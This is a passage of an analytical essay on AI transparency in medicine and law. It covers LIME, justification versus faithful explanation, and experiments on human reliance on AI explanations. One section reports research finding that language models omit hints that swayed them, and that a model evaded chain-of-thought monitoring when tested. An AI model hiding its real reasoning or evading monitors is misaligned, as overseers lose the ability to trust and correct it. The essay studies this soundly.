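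Humphreys thinks that even a very low failure rate can be misleading. He argues that if a program that identifies suspects accuses one innocent person, people may have grounds to stop regarding it as reliable, even though a single error barely changes its overall accuracy. Durán replies that such errors happen when an indicator is missing, incorrect or inadequate, and that reliabilists can set conditions for suspending or revising their assessment of a system.

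How much a single error should matter depends partly on the threshold for relying on an output without checking it, L/(G + L). Suppose a wrong output does 1,000 times as much harm as a right one does good. The user should then rely on the system only if it fails less than about once in 1,000 cases, and by the rule of three she would need about 3,000 tests without a failure to be confident of that. One failure in those tests would raise the upper limit on the failure rate to about 1.6 in 1,000, which is above what she can accept. Humphreys is therefore right that one error can change the verdict, and a reliabilist can agree with him.

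### From the mechanism to the evidence

Reliabilism still requires transparency, but mostly about the evidence that a system is reliable rather than about how the system works. If that evidence is good enough, the physician does not have to follow the computation behind each diagnosis. But she, or someone acting for her, does have to know which version the testers used and on which patients they tested it. Similarly, Wood's soldiers can rely on their weapons system's test record only if they attended the tests or someone tells them what the conditions were.

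*Responsible use of AI and robotics in medicine* similarly does not require medical AI to be fully explainable in a technical sense. It does call for four things, all of which a vendor can provide for a network that nobody understands: documented training and validation data, accessible error rates, a clear statement of what the system is for, and ways of recording disagreements between the system and clinicians.

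Tests can miss dangers that knowing how a system works can reveal. Durán describes research by Caruana and colleagues on a neural network that predicted the risk from pneumonia. The network rated patients with asthma as low-risk. This was statistically correct, because hospitals usually sent such patients straight to intensive care, where the extra treatment kept more of them alive. A hospital that used these ratings to decide whom to send home could have killed people. More testing on patients from the same hospitals would not have revealed the danger, because the predictions were right about those patients. Caruana and colleagues preferred a less accurate model that let them see and correct how asthma affected the score.

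One could reply that the network correctly predicted who would die given the usual care, and that the mistake would be to use it to decide whom to admit. For that decision, a hospital needs to know who would die without that care. A clear statement of what the system is for would prevent this mistake, but the person writing it has to notice the difference between the two questions. A model that visibly counts asthma in a patient's favour makes the difference much easier to notice.

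*Critical Engagement* describes a further benefit for doctors, who could assess a model's reasons as they would a colleague's and revise their own judgements in response. An error rate, however low, gives them no reasons to assess. But they will learn about the model this way only if the reasons it displays actually produced its output.

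## Explanations: the system's actual reasons and good reasons

Suppose the physician's system diagnoses pneumonia and adds that the patient has a fever, a cough and a shadow on the left lung. These are good reasons for the diagnosis, and she can check all three. But the system may have responded to something else, such as marks left by the portable scanner her hospital uses for its sickest patients. She would then know why pneumonia is likely but not why the system returned that diagnosis.

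An explanation is faithful if it describes what actually produced the output. A system is justifiable if it can show why its output is correct, whatever process produced it. A person's actual reason for a decision can also differ from the reason the decision is right. A doctor might order a heart scan because the patient reminds him of his late brother, and the scan might be right because the patient has chest pain.

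The kind of explanation the physician needs depends on what she is deciding. She needs good reasons to believe the diagnosis when treating this patient, but she needs to know what the system responds to when deciding whether to rely on it next week. If it responds to the use of a portable scanner, it could give the same diagnosis to a patient who only has a broken rib.

### How LIME explains a single output

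Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, proposed a method called LIME for explaining the outputs of any classifier, a program that sorts cases into categories. LIME treats the classifier as a black box. It relies on the idea that a model too complicated to describe as a whole may behave simply in the neighbourhood of one case, much as a winding road is nearly straight over a few metres. For a scan, it works as follows:

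1. It divides the scan into patches that a person can recognise.
2. It makes many variants of the scan by greying out patches at random.
3. It runs the classifier on every variant and records the scores.
4. It gives each variant a weight, which is larger the more the variant resembles the original scan.
5. It fits a simple model to the weighted scores, using only a few patches.
6. It shows the user the patches that count most in the simple model.

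The simple model has the form

g = a + b₁z₁ + b₂z₂ + …,

where each z is 1 if a patch is present and 0 if it is greyed out. LIME chooses a and the b's to make the sum of π × (f − g)² over all the variants as small as possible. Here f is the classifier's score for a variant and π is the variant's weight. A positive b means that the patch raises the score, and a negative one means that it lowers it.

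The tiny network described earlier shows what can go wrong. Its score is the difference in brightness between matching spots on the two lungs. Suppose both spots have a brightness of 0.9, so the score is 0. Removing a spot sets its brightness to 0, and each removal halves a variant's weight.

| Spots left in the scan | Weight | Network's score | Simple model's score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Both | 1 | 0 | 0.2 |
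| Left only | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Right only | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Neither | 0.25 | 0 | 0.8 |

The best simple model is g = 0.8 − 0.3z₁ − 0.3z₂. In this model each bright spot counts against disease, which is roughly true as long as the other spot is there. But a radiologist would wrongly infer that the network rates a scan with no bright spots as the most likely to show disease, and she would not learn that the network compares the two lungs. No choice of a and b's could express a comparison. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that a faithful simple model may not exist when a classifier's behavior is this complicated even close to the case. They point out that one can measure how badly the simple model fits and show the user the result.

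### What LIME finds and what it misses

LIME can expose faults that accuracy figures miss. Ribeiro and colleagues examined a classifier that sorted messages from online discussion groups into those about Christianity and those about atheism. It classified 94 per cent of the messages held back for testing correctly, but LIME showed that it relied on words from the message headers, such as "Posting" and "Host". "Posting" appeared in 22 per cent of the training messages, and 99 per cent of those were in the atheism group. The classifier got only 57.3 per cent of web pages from elsewhere right. A version trained without many of the misleading words scored 69.0 per cent on these pages, though it did worse on the original test.

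They also deliberately trained a bad classifier to tell wolves from huskies, using 20 photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. It learned to detect snow. After seeing LIME's explanations, 25 of 27 graduate students mentioned snow as a possible cue, compared with 12 beforehand.

The researchers tested whether LIME's explanations were faithful by applying it to very simple classifiers, where they already knew which words mattered. LIME recovered more than 90 per cent of these words. This is encouraging, but the same test isn't possible on a large neural network, because nobody already knows which words matter to it.

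LIME cannot detect some influences because of how it divides up the case. If a classifier labels sepia photographs "retro", greying out patches will not reveal that it responds to the overall colour. LIME could likewise miss a diagnostic system's response to a scanner's overall contrast. Scans with grey patches are also unlike anything in the system's training data, so its scores for them may reveal little about how it treats real scans. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) adds that the fitting itself involves several sources of uncertainty. For example, LIME draws its variants at random, so two runs on the same scan may highlight different patches.

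### The argument that justifiability is enough

Suppose LIME worked perfectly. Muralidharan and Savulescu, two philosophers writing in 2026, think it would still give users the wrong kind of information. They argue that justifiability serves every purpose for which people want transparency, by which they mean openness of a system's inner workings. They imagine a black-box system that makes recommendations and a second model that writes an argument for each one. The argument need not match how the first system reached its recommendation. Their reasoning is roughly this:

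- Users and the people affected by a decision need to know whether the decision is correct.
- What makes a decision correct is a matter of the facts of the case and the relevant standards, and not of how a system arrived at it.
- Systems usually arrive at their outputs through proxies, which are features that merely tend to accompany the facts that matter.
- A faithful explanation therefore reveals proxies, whereas a good justification presents the facts that matter.
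- A system that can justify its outputs does not also need to be transparent.

In their main example, a patient named Dave has late-stage cancer. Chemotherapy might extend his life by a few years, but it would probably give him mouth ulcers and take away his appetite, and Dave sees little point in living if he cannot enjoy food with his community. A system recommends palliative care, partly because of his ethnic group. If Dave learned only that the system had considered his ethnicity, he might reject a recommendation that suits him. A justification would instead remind his physician, Susan, how much food matters to him. She had overlooked this, even though his background was in her notes.

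Muralidharan and Savulescu also discuss a real system that Obermeyer and colleagues studied in 2019. It allocated healthcare resources according to patients' expected medical costs, as a proxy for their medical need. Its cost predictions were accurate, but Black patients were sicker than white patients with the same costs, so the system underestimated Black patients' need. Someone who followed every step of the calculation would learn how the system predicted costs, but not whether cost was the right thing to predict.

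Transparency does not supply the standard for judging a decision, but this case shows why a justification may not be enough. A second model could have generated the justification that a patient had made few recent hospital visits, which sounds like a sensible reason to give the extra care to someone else. To find the bias, someone had to know that the system was predicting costs and then compare costs with illness.

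### Fairness, planning, challenge and trust

Muralidharan and Savulescu apply their argument to four purposes. Someone planning how to get a loan, for instance, may gain nothing from learning that a bank's system counts his race against him, since he cannot change his race. It would help him more to know what standards a reasonable banker applies, because the banker makes the final decision. They think that a decision is open to challenge only if it fails to meet the relevant standards, and that a justification shows whether it meets them. They say that judging fairness requires comparing many decisions and checking that the reasons given for them are consistent, so a single explanation, or even a fully open model, is not enough.

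Their argument about trust is that any attempt to justify a mistaken output must itself contain a mistake, which an expert user can catch. This would be true if justifications were proofs, but a medical argument can reason well from true facts and still reach a false conclusion. A fever, a cough and a shadow on the lung support a diagnosis of pneumonia even if the patient turns out to have cancer, and the argument contains no error for the physician to catch.

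Muralidharan and Savulescu object only to requiring transparency about a system's inner workings. They recommend regular audits and openness about training data and validation. The practical dispute is therefore whether anyone also needs to know what a particular output depended on.

### Two systems that disagree

A reliabilist such as Durán might object that a system's record alone determines how far to trust it, so a justification adds nothing. Muralidharan and Savulescu illustrate this objection with two systems. System A is right 99 per cent of the time but gives no reasons, while System B is right 80 per cent of the time and gives arguments for its answers. If they disagree, it seems that the user should follow A. Muralidharan and Savulescu reply that this depends on the content of B's argument, which may include a reason to think that A is wrong in this case.

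Suppose the question has a yes-or-no answer and the systems' errors are independent. In 1,000 such questions, A will be right and B wrong about 198 times, and B will be right and A wrong about 8 times. So when they disagree, A is right about 96 per cent of the time (198/206).

Now suppose that B's arguments look sound to the physician 90 per cent of the time when B is right and 10 per cent of the time when it is wrong. A sound-looking argument is then nine times as likely when B is right as when it is wrong, so the odds in A's favour fall from 198:8 to 198:72. A still has about a 73 per cent chance of being right. If the physician followed B whenever its argument convinced her, then over 1,000 questions she would correct about 7 of A's errors but replace about 20 of its correct answers with wrong ones. Her accuracy would fall from 99 to about 97.7 per cent.

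The physician would have equal reason to follow either system only if B's argument were about 25 times more likely to look sound when B is right than when B is wrong. Some arguments are that good, such as one that points to a laboratory result ruling out A's diagnosis. If the physician confirms the result, she should follow B. Muralidharan and Savulescu are right that a justification can outweigh a track record, but it has to be much more than just convincing.

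B's arguments are more useful if the physician has no access to A. Of 100 outputs from B, 74 will come with an argument that looks sound to her, and about 97 per cent of those will be correct. Of the other 26, only about 31 per cent will be correct. She could accept the first group and investigate the second, which she could not do if she knew only that B's average accuracy was 80 per cent.

All of this depends on the physician's ability to tell good arguments from bad ones. If B writes equally convincing arguments for its right and wrong answers, the arguments don't help her tell which answers are right. Muralidharan and Savulescu accept that people can be fooled, but reply that an argument can be good whether or not its readers recognise this, that a justifiable system can also be highly reliable, and that people are better at finding mistakes in someone else's reasoning than at reasoning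 soundly themselves. The last reply is the most useful to the physician, but it may not hold for a model that writes persuasively.

### When a good justification hides a bad process

A convincing justification can also conceal that a system treats people unfairly. Muralidharan and Savulescu raise this objection themselves. Suppose Sam, a Black man with a credit score of 680, applies for a loan. The bank's system rejects him, and the second model's justification is that his score is below 720 and his income is too low. That would be a reasonable standard if the bank applied it to everyone, but the bank usually rejects white applicants only if their scores are below about 660. The banker sees a reasonable argument for each decision and may not remember the previous argument.

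They answer that regular audits of the stated reasons would expose the two thresholds. This would work if the second model always cited credit scores, but it could cite Sam's income, the next Black applicant's short time in his job and a third's lack of savings. Each reason would be respectable, and an auditor who compared them might find no contradiction. A better test would be to submit the same application twice, changing only the applicant's race or details that indicate it, such as his name and address. This would show what the output depended on, which a justification need not do, without anyone having to inspect the system's inner workings.

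Muralidharan and Savulescu also suggest that the process inside the system matters less than the banker's, since she makes the decision and may base it only on the stated reasons. But the system influences which applicants she sees a case for and which she sees a case against. If it supplies good arguments against Black applicants and good arguments for similar white applicants, she can weigh each argument honestly and still apply a double standard.

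The problem also arises where unfairness is not at issue, as with the wolf classifier. When it labels a photo of a wolf in the snow "wolf", a second model could correctly justify the label by citing the animal's long legs and narrow chest. A user who read many such justifications would come to trust the classifier, but it would still label a husky in the snow "wolf". Each justification supports a single output, and the user can't predict where the classifier will fail unless she knows that it responds to snow.

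### Whether language models' written reasoning is faithful

Many language models write a chain of thought, a series of reasoning steps, before they answer. Muralidharan and Savulescu suggest that such models are arguably already justifiable in their sense. A user can check the steps as she would anyone's argument. But developers also read the steps, or scan them with software, to find out what a model is doing, and for that the steps have to be faithful.

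Researchers test whether a model's stated reasons are its actual reasons by planting hints. They ask a model a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint that points to a wrong answer. If the model switches to the hinted answer, the hint probably influenced it, and a faithful account would mention the hint. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports a 2023 finding by Turpin and colleagues that features such as an answer suggested by a supposed expert swayed models whose written reasoning never mentioned them. It also reports Anthropic's 2025 tests of two early reasoning models, which are trained to write long chains of thought. Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hints in 25 per cent of the cases where they had changed its answer, and DeepSeek-R1 did so in 39 per cent.

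Young extended the tests to 12 models whose weights are public, and found 10,276 cases in which a model switched to the hinted answer. The written reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7 per cent of these cases, but the rate ranged from 39.7 to 89.9 per cent across models. Larger models were not consistently more faithful. The rate also varied with the kind of hint.

| What the hint claimed | Cases in which the reasoning acknowledged it |
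| --- | --- |
| The model chose this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 53.9% |
| Data attached to the question give this as the answer | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% |
| Someone got this answer from the key without permission | 79.4% |

These figures depend heavily on how one counts an acknowledgement. Another language model made the judgements in the table, but when Young used a keyword search followed by a vote of three models, the overall rate rose to 82.6 per cent, and one model's rate rose from 68.3 to 98.9 per cent. His rate for DeepSeek-R1 was 74.8 per cent, almost twice Anthropic's, perhaps because his hints were more explicit and his criteria looser. The tests show that models often leave out something that influenced them, but do not establish the rate.

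Users who read only the final answer learn much less. In a rough keyword count, about 87.5 per cent of the chains of thought mentioned the hint, compared with 28.6 per cent of the answers. Young suggests the models systematically suppress this information. A simpler explanation is that answers are short and nobody asked the models to list their influences.

A chain of thought that mentions no improper influence is only limited evidence that there was none. Suppose that such influences affect 20 per cent of a model's answers and that the model mentions them 25 per cent of the time. If an answer's reasoning mentions none, the probability that there was one falls only from 20 to 16 per cent. If the model mentioned them 90 per cent of the time, the probability would fall to about 2 per cent. Researchers measure these disclosure rates by planting hints, and nobody knows the rates for influences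 that researchers haven't thought to test.

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint. For example, a professor's opinion might lead a model to reconsider an option, find an argument for it and write down only that argument. If the argument helped produce the answer, the text would be incomplete but not false. This is a fair criticism of treating every omission as a fabrication. But users still need to know about the professor's opinion if they want to judge whether the model would have reached the same answer without it.

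### Looking inside the model instead

In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) studied what Anthropic's Claude models can report about their own processing. For each word in a model's vocabulary, they calculated the pattern of internal activity that makes the model more likely to produce that word later. Anthropic's summary of the research, *A global workspace in language models* (2026), distinguishes these patterns from a chain of thought because they can be active when the model writes nothing about them.

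In one experiment, a model read a passage in Spanish, and the researchers replaced the pattern for "Spanish" with the one for "French". The model then said that the passage was in French, and when asked for a famous author in that language, it named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote in Spanish.

A similar experiment concerned the length of lines in a text. When asked how many characters a line contained, the model answered 46 before a swap and 65 after it. But when it continued the text, it broke the line in the same place with or without the swap. The model therefore used different information to report the line's length than to decide where to break it. Before the swap the two agreed, and the model's reports were nearly always correct, so the experiment shows only that they can differ.

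In other tasks, changing the reportable patterns changed the answer. When asked how many legs the animal that spins webs has, a model answered 8, but it answered 6 after Gurnee and colleagues replaced its internal pattern for "spider" with the one for "ant". They found that such patterns accounted for at most a tenth of the variation in the model's internal activity but mattered a great deal in tasks that required several steps of reasoning. A model's account of its reasoning may therefore be more reliable for multi-step problems than for skills it exercises automatically, although the researchers did not test written explanations in this way.

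More capable models will not necessarily write more faithful reasoning. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra, released in September, reports that the model's chain of thought was harder to monitor than its predecessor's. Astra was better at controlling what it wrote there and less likely to include incriminating information. These findings came largely from tests in which OpenAI instructed the model to evade monitoring, and OpenAI also found that Astra broke safety and security restrictions less often than the earlier model. But it concluded that developers need other ways to examine models besides reading their chains of thought.

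Astra also reportedly uses a looped design, which lets a model repeat part of its internal computation before it writes anything. Fortune (2026) reported that several safety experts were alarmed, less by Astra itself than by the possibility that other companies would take the technique further, until people could no longer read any of a model's reasoning steps.

A model's written reasoning can differ from the process that produced its answer, so the physician should treat it as an argument to check. If the model writes that a patient's potassium is high, she can look up the level, and the argument is no worse if the model reached its diagnosis in some other way. But she should not infer from the text that nothing else affected the diagnosis.

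### What the law asks of an explanation

Article 15 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right to meaningful information about the logic involved in automated decisions about them. The EU's Court of Justice considered what this means in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* in February 2025. A mobile phone company had refused a woman a contract costing 10 euros a month because the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had concluded from an automated assessment that she could not afford it.

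The Court held that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to her personal data, and that she had to be able to understand it. A complex formula would not be enough, nor would a detailed description of every step. The agency might instead tell her how far different data about her would have changed the result. If it believed this would reveal a trade secret, it had to show the information to the regulator or a court, which would weigh the agency's interests against hers.

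The words "actually applied" require a faithful explanation, though not an account of every calculation. A sensible reason that the agency could have used but did not would not meet the requirement. A faithful explanation is a better basis for challenging a decision than Muralidharan and Savulescu allow. If the agency had confused the woman with someone of the same name who had unpaid debts, she could expose the mistake only if she learned that the debts had affected the decision. A justification based on her modest income might be reasonable and still leave the mistake hidden. If an explanation states how different data would have changed the result, a regulator can also test it by running the system again.

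Article 86 of the AI Act gives a further right to people who are significantly affected by a decision based on certain high-risk AI systems and believe it has harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights. They can ask the organisation that used the system for a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The organisation must explain both the system's output and what it did with that output. Credit scoring and recruitment are among the uses covered.

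Article 86 of the Act was originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. In July 2026 the National Law Review reported, in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, that an amendment had postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The December 2027 date applies to the systems that Article 86 covers, so people probably cannot make much use of the right before then, even if the article keeps its original date.

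Article 86 covers only the uses listed in an annex to the Act, and these do not include a diagnostic system that is high-risk only because it is a medical device. The physician's patient would therefore have no right under Article 86 to learn what part the system played in his diagnosis, though data protection law or his country's medical law might give him one.

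## What transparency does to people's reliance

Even a faithful explanation helps the physician only if it leads her to accept more of her system's correct diagnoses and fewer of its wrong ones. An explanation that makes her accept every diagnosis more readily raises her trust without calibrating it.

### Telling better calibration from higher trust

In a typical experiment, participants answer questions with advice from an AI system, and the researchers know which advice is wrong. Some participants see only the advice, while others also see an explanation. The researchers then compare how often each group accepts correct advice and wrong advice.

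Suppose people who get no explanations accept 70 per cent of correct advice and 50 per cent of wrong advice. If explanations raise these figures to 80 and 60, people trust the advice more but are no better at telling correct advice from wrong. If the figures instead become 75 and 35, people have become better at telling them apart.

Accuracy alone can hide the difference. Let p be the share of advice that is right, r the share of right advice that people accept, and w the share of wrong advice that they accept. On yes-or-no questions, where rejecting a wrong answer means giving the right one, people's accuracy is

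pr + (1 − p)(1 − w).

Suppose transparency leads people to accept 80 per cent of a system's correct advice instead of 70 per cent, and 60 per cent of its wrong advice instead of 50 per cent. If people are right whenever they accept correct advice or reject wrong advice, their accuracy stays at 60 per cent with a system that is right half the time. With a system that is right 90 per cent of the time, their accuracy rises from 68 to 76 per cent, simply because they accept more advice from a good source.

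Researchers also have to separate the effect of an explanation from that of the advice. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) does this by revealing information in stages within a single decision. It recommends judging AI support by how well people perform and recover from errors, as well as by their confidence and trust.

Many studies have measured only trust. Atf and Lewis (2025), in *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?*, combined 90 studies, mostly of AI that does not generate text or images, and found a correlation of about 0.2 between a system's explainability and people's trust in it. That correlation accounts for about 4 per cent of the variation in trust. Two-thirds of the studies measured trust mainly with surveys and questionnaires. A stronger correlation would not necessarily be better, because explanations that made people trust a bad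 system would also strengthen it.

### Amounts of information and unwelcome outcomes

*How Much Information?* (Kizilcec, 2016) tested 103 students on an online course who had graded one another's work. An algorithm adjusted the grades to allow for differences between graders. Some students saw only their final grade, some also read a short explanation of the adjustment, and some saw the original grades and the calculation as well. Students who received a lower grade than they expected trusted the system less, unless they had read the short explanation. Adding the original grades and the calculation lowered their trust again. Among students who got the grade they expected, the amount of information did not affect trust.

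Kizilcec measured students' trust, but not whether they were right to trust the grades. The result therefore doesn't establish that a moderate amount of transparency is best, although people often read it that way. If the full calculation had exposed a real flaw in the algorithm, a fall in trust would have been an improvement.

A much larger experiment did not find the same pattern. Esch, Werner and colleagues (2025), in *AI Resource Allocation*, gave 929 people in Germany four simulated decisions in which an AI system allocated work tasks, working-time arrangements, garden plots and kindergarten places. One group received no explanation. Another read a short list of the factors the system had considered. The third received a description of the algorithm, a diagram of a neural network and a table of other participants' preferences. Each participant got what they wanted in half of the decisions.

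The strongest predictor of participants' trust was whether they got the outcome they wanted. There was strong evidence that the amount of transparency made no overall difference to trust, and no sign that it mattered more after a disappointing outcome. Kizilcec's result may have differed because his students had a real grade at stake, but his sample was also small enough for chance to have played a part.

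Trust is poorly calibrated when it depends on getting a favourable outcome. If several people want the same garden plot, even an excellent allocation system will turn down most of them. Similarly, a patient's trust in a hospital's waiting-list software may reflect his place on the list more than the quality of the software.

### Explanations and missed errors

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh et al., 2021) reports a series of experiments in which 3,800 participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a statistical model. Some participants could see how much weight the model gave to each feature, such as the number of bathrooms, while others saw only its estimates. People who saw a simple model's weights were better at predicting its estimates, but they did not follow them more closely. People who saw the weights were also worse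 at correcting the model when it made a large mistake about an unusual apartment. The paper suggests that the extra numbers overloaded them, making the mistakes harder to notice.

In the same year, Bansal and colleagues published *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* Online workers judged whether reviews were positive or negative, or answered questions from an American law school admission test, with advice from a system about as accurate as they were. The workers did better with the advice than either they or the system did alone. Explanations did not increase this benefit, but made the workers more likely to accept the advice whether it was right or wrong.

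Language models now supply explanations without being asked. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, showed 308 American adults answers to factual questions, such as whether more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. Each person saw eight answers, half of them wrong. The researchers varied whether an answer came with an explanation and whether it came with source links. The table gives the percentage of participants' final answers that agreed with the model's.

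| What accompanied the answer | Agreed when the model was right | Agreed when the model was wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 67.2 | 78.2 |
| Explanation | 78.2 | 82.8 |
| Sources | 73.4 | 68.2 |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9 | 76.9 |

Without explanations or sources, people agreed with wrong answers more often than with right ones. This was because the study used questions that fewer than half of the people in a pilot study could answer, so the wrong answers tended to look plausible. Explanations increased agreement with both right and wrong answers. Sources alone increased agreement with right answers and reduced it with wrong ones, which is what better calibration requires.

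The best choice still depends on how good the model is. Suppose people behaved the same way with a model that was right 92 per cent of the time. In every 100 answers, explanations alone would lead them to accept about 4.4 more right answers than sources alone would, but also about 1.2 more wrong ones. Explanations would be better unless accepting a wrong answer did nearly four times as much harm as accepting a right one did good. For the physician, whose errors do nine times as much harm, sources would be better.

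Some explanations in the experiment contradicted themselves. One included the claim that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for South America, which makes Brazil's share about half. People agreed with wrong answers 69.7 per cent of the time when the explanation was inconsistent, compared with 83.3 per cent when it was consistent. However, only three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers were inconsistent, and Kim and colleagues did not create the contradictions, so those three questions may have differed from the others in other ways.

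Other recent results are mixed. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), explanations by language models increased reliance on inaccurate predictions at least as much as on accurate ones and did not make people's decisions more accurate on average. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations raised the share of cases in which people relied on advice appropriately by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another, without measurably reducing how often people corrected wrong advice. But the study did not find that the effect of explanations differed between right and wrong advice, so the gain is not clear evidence that explanations helped people tell the two apart.

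### Showing people a model's reasoning

A model's chain of thought might seem more useful than an argument it writes afterwards, because readers could spot the step where the model went wrong. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, tested this with problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam. The participants had finished high school, so they knew some of the science but could rarely solve the problems. Each participant judged eight answers from DeepSeek R1, half of them wrong, and earned a bonus for every correct judgement. Each group had 25 people.

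| What accompanied the answer | Accepted right answers (%) | Accepted wrong answers (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 60.4 | 54.2 |
| Full reasoning | 75.0 | 54.0 |
| Summary of the reasoning | 66.0 | 51.0 |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0 | 58.0 |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7 | 46.9 |

In the study by Palod and colleagues, people who saw the full reasoning trace accepted many more right answers than people who saw no explanation, and no more wrong ones, so they were better at telling the two apart. This does not support the paper's conclusion that reasoning traces make people accept answers regardless of whether they are correct. That conclusion fits the results for one-sided arguments better. People accepted wrong answers least often when they saw two-sided arguments, but each group made only about 100 judgements of wrong answers, so a difference of seven points could easily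 be chance.

Participants' opinions of the explanations were a poor guide to their value. In 83 per cent of cases, they said the one-sided argument helped them understand how the AI had reached its answer, although a different model had written the argument afterwards. They said the same of the full reasoning in 56.5 per cent of cases.

Lim, Shin and Hong (2026), in *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, showed 50 people GPT-5's reasoning in six formats, with a single error inserted into some examples. People preferred formats that began with a plan or divided the problem into parts, but they were better at finding errors in a plain sequence of steps. With the preferred formats, they also more often reported errors in reasoning that had none.

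Displayed reasoning can also distract people from what they alone know. In *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge* (Chen, Gao and Liang, 2025), 752 people acted as hiring managers. For the first 20 candidates, they and the AI system both had ratings of education and experience. For the next 20, the participants also had a rating of how well the candidate's personality suited the job. They knew the system did not have this rating, which was the most important of the three.

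In the second phase, people who did not see the system's reasoning agreed with it 77.3 per cent of the time, while those who saw the long reasoning agreed 81.7 per cent of the time. A shorter version had almost the same effect. The extra rating increased accuracy by 18.2 percentage points for people who saw no reasoning but by only 15.0 for those who saw the long version. Part of this difference may be because people who saw the reasoning did slightly better in the first phase and so had less room to improve. Even so, the result suggests that a fluent explanation may make the physician give too little weight to her own reasons when she knows something the system did not take into account.

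### When people and AI do worse together

The experiments described so far mostly compare people who receive different kinds of help. A hospital also needs to know whether a physician with a system does better than the system alone. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), the meta-analysis mentioned in the discussion of deference, combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. It expressed each difference as Hedges' g, the gap between two groups in standard deviations, which measure how much scores vary.

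On average, people with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (g = −0.23). The combination beat both when the person was better than the AI (g = 0.46), but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (g = −0.54).

Two tasks from one of the experiments illustrate the division. In detecting fake hotel reviews, the AI was right 73 per cent of the time, people alone 55 per cent, and people with the AI 69 per cent. In identifying birds, the AI was again right 73 per cent of the time, but people alone were right 81 per cent and people with the AI 90 per cent. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to believe the AI, which would mean that the people who most need its help are the least able to spot its mistakes.

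Neither explanations nor displays of the AI's confidence made a significant difference in this analysis. The researchers suggested that the field should focus less on both and more on dividing work between people and machines.

An update found, unlike the earlier analysis, that people gained more from AI when it provided explanations. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) used AI agents to find and analyse experiments with generative AI, and its October 2026 version covers 420 papers. People with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53), but in the 171 comparisons that also measured the AI alone, they did worse than whichever was better alone, the person or the AI (g = −0.35). The gain from explanations is relative to people working alone. If the AI was usually better than the person, explanations could have produced this gain just by making people accept more of its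 advice, as in the earlier example of the system that was right 90 per cent of the time.

The association may have other causes, since experiments with explanations may differ from the rest in other ways. The researchers personally checked only 30 papers at each stage, so the AI agents may have introduced errors. Dividing the work between the person and the AI was associated with better results on both comparisons, though this finding is exploratory too.

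### Why the results conflict

The effect of transparency on reliance depends partly on what the user is shown. A language model can argue fluently for a wrong answer as well as a right one, so its argument mostly raises trust, whether or not the answer is correct. Sources, contradictions and arguments against the answer can give a user reasons to reject it. But sources help only if they are relevant and people read them. Kim and colleagues supplied real and generally accurate sources, whereas *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) notes earlier evidence that citations can increase trust even when they give an answer little support.

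Reliance also depends on how much effort it takes to check the AI's advice. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023) argued that people weigh this effort against what they stand to gain. Across five studies, 731 participants tried to find the exit of a maze with advice from a simulated AI. Explanations reduced reliance on wrong advice when the maze was hard and the explanation made the advice easy to check. They helped much less when checking them took about as much effort as solving the maze. People also relied less on wrong advice when they could earn more for a correct answer.

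In the earlier example of common and rare cases, a check reduced the physician's gain by 0.5, so it was worthwhile only in the rare ones. If an explanation lowered that reduction to 0.1 without making the check less thorough, she should check every case, and her average gain would rise from 0.68 to 0.82. An outline around a suspected fracture might do this by letting her look straight at the right part of the scan. A page of text about the system's reasoning might take longer to read than the scan.

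Many users will not make even the small effort of opening a source. In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, 189 of the 308 participants never did. When the model was wrong, participants gave the right answer 37.0 per cent of the time if they had opened a source and 24.2 per cent if they had not, although those who opened sources may have been more careful to begin with. *PaperTrail* (2026) describes experiments that forced people to make more effort by hiding the direct answer or marking uncertain words. People relied less on wrong answers, but they often took more time, and their reliance did not reliably improve overall.

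Skill affects both what people can check and how much they need an explanation. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) cites evidence that people with less expertise are more likely to rely too much on AI. Palod and colleagues asked participants how well they could solve each problem. When participants said they knew the answer, they judged correctly 80.0 per cent of the time with no explanation and 63.6 per cent with the full reasoning. When they said they could not solve the problem, the reasoning raised their accuracy from 46.7 to 58.9 per cent. These groups were small, but the pattern makes sense. Someone who already knows the answer gains little from an explanation and can be talked out of it, while someone who could not have found the answer may still be able to follow the steps.

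A skilled physician is likely to gain most from an explanation that points her to evidence she can quickly assess. Her patient, who can't read a scan, may gain more from a second doctor's opinion.

### How far the experiments apply

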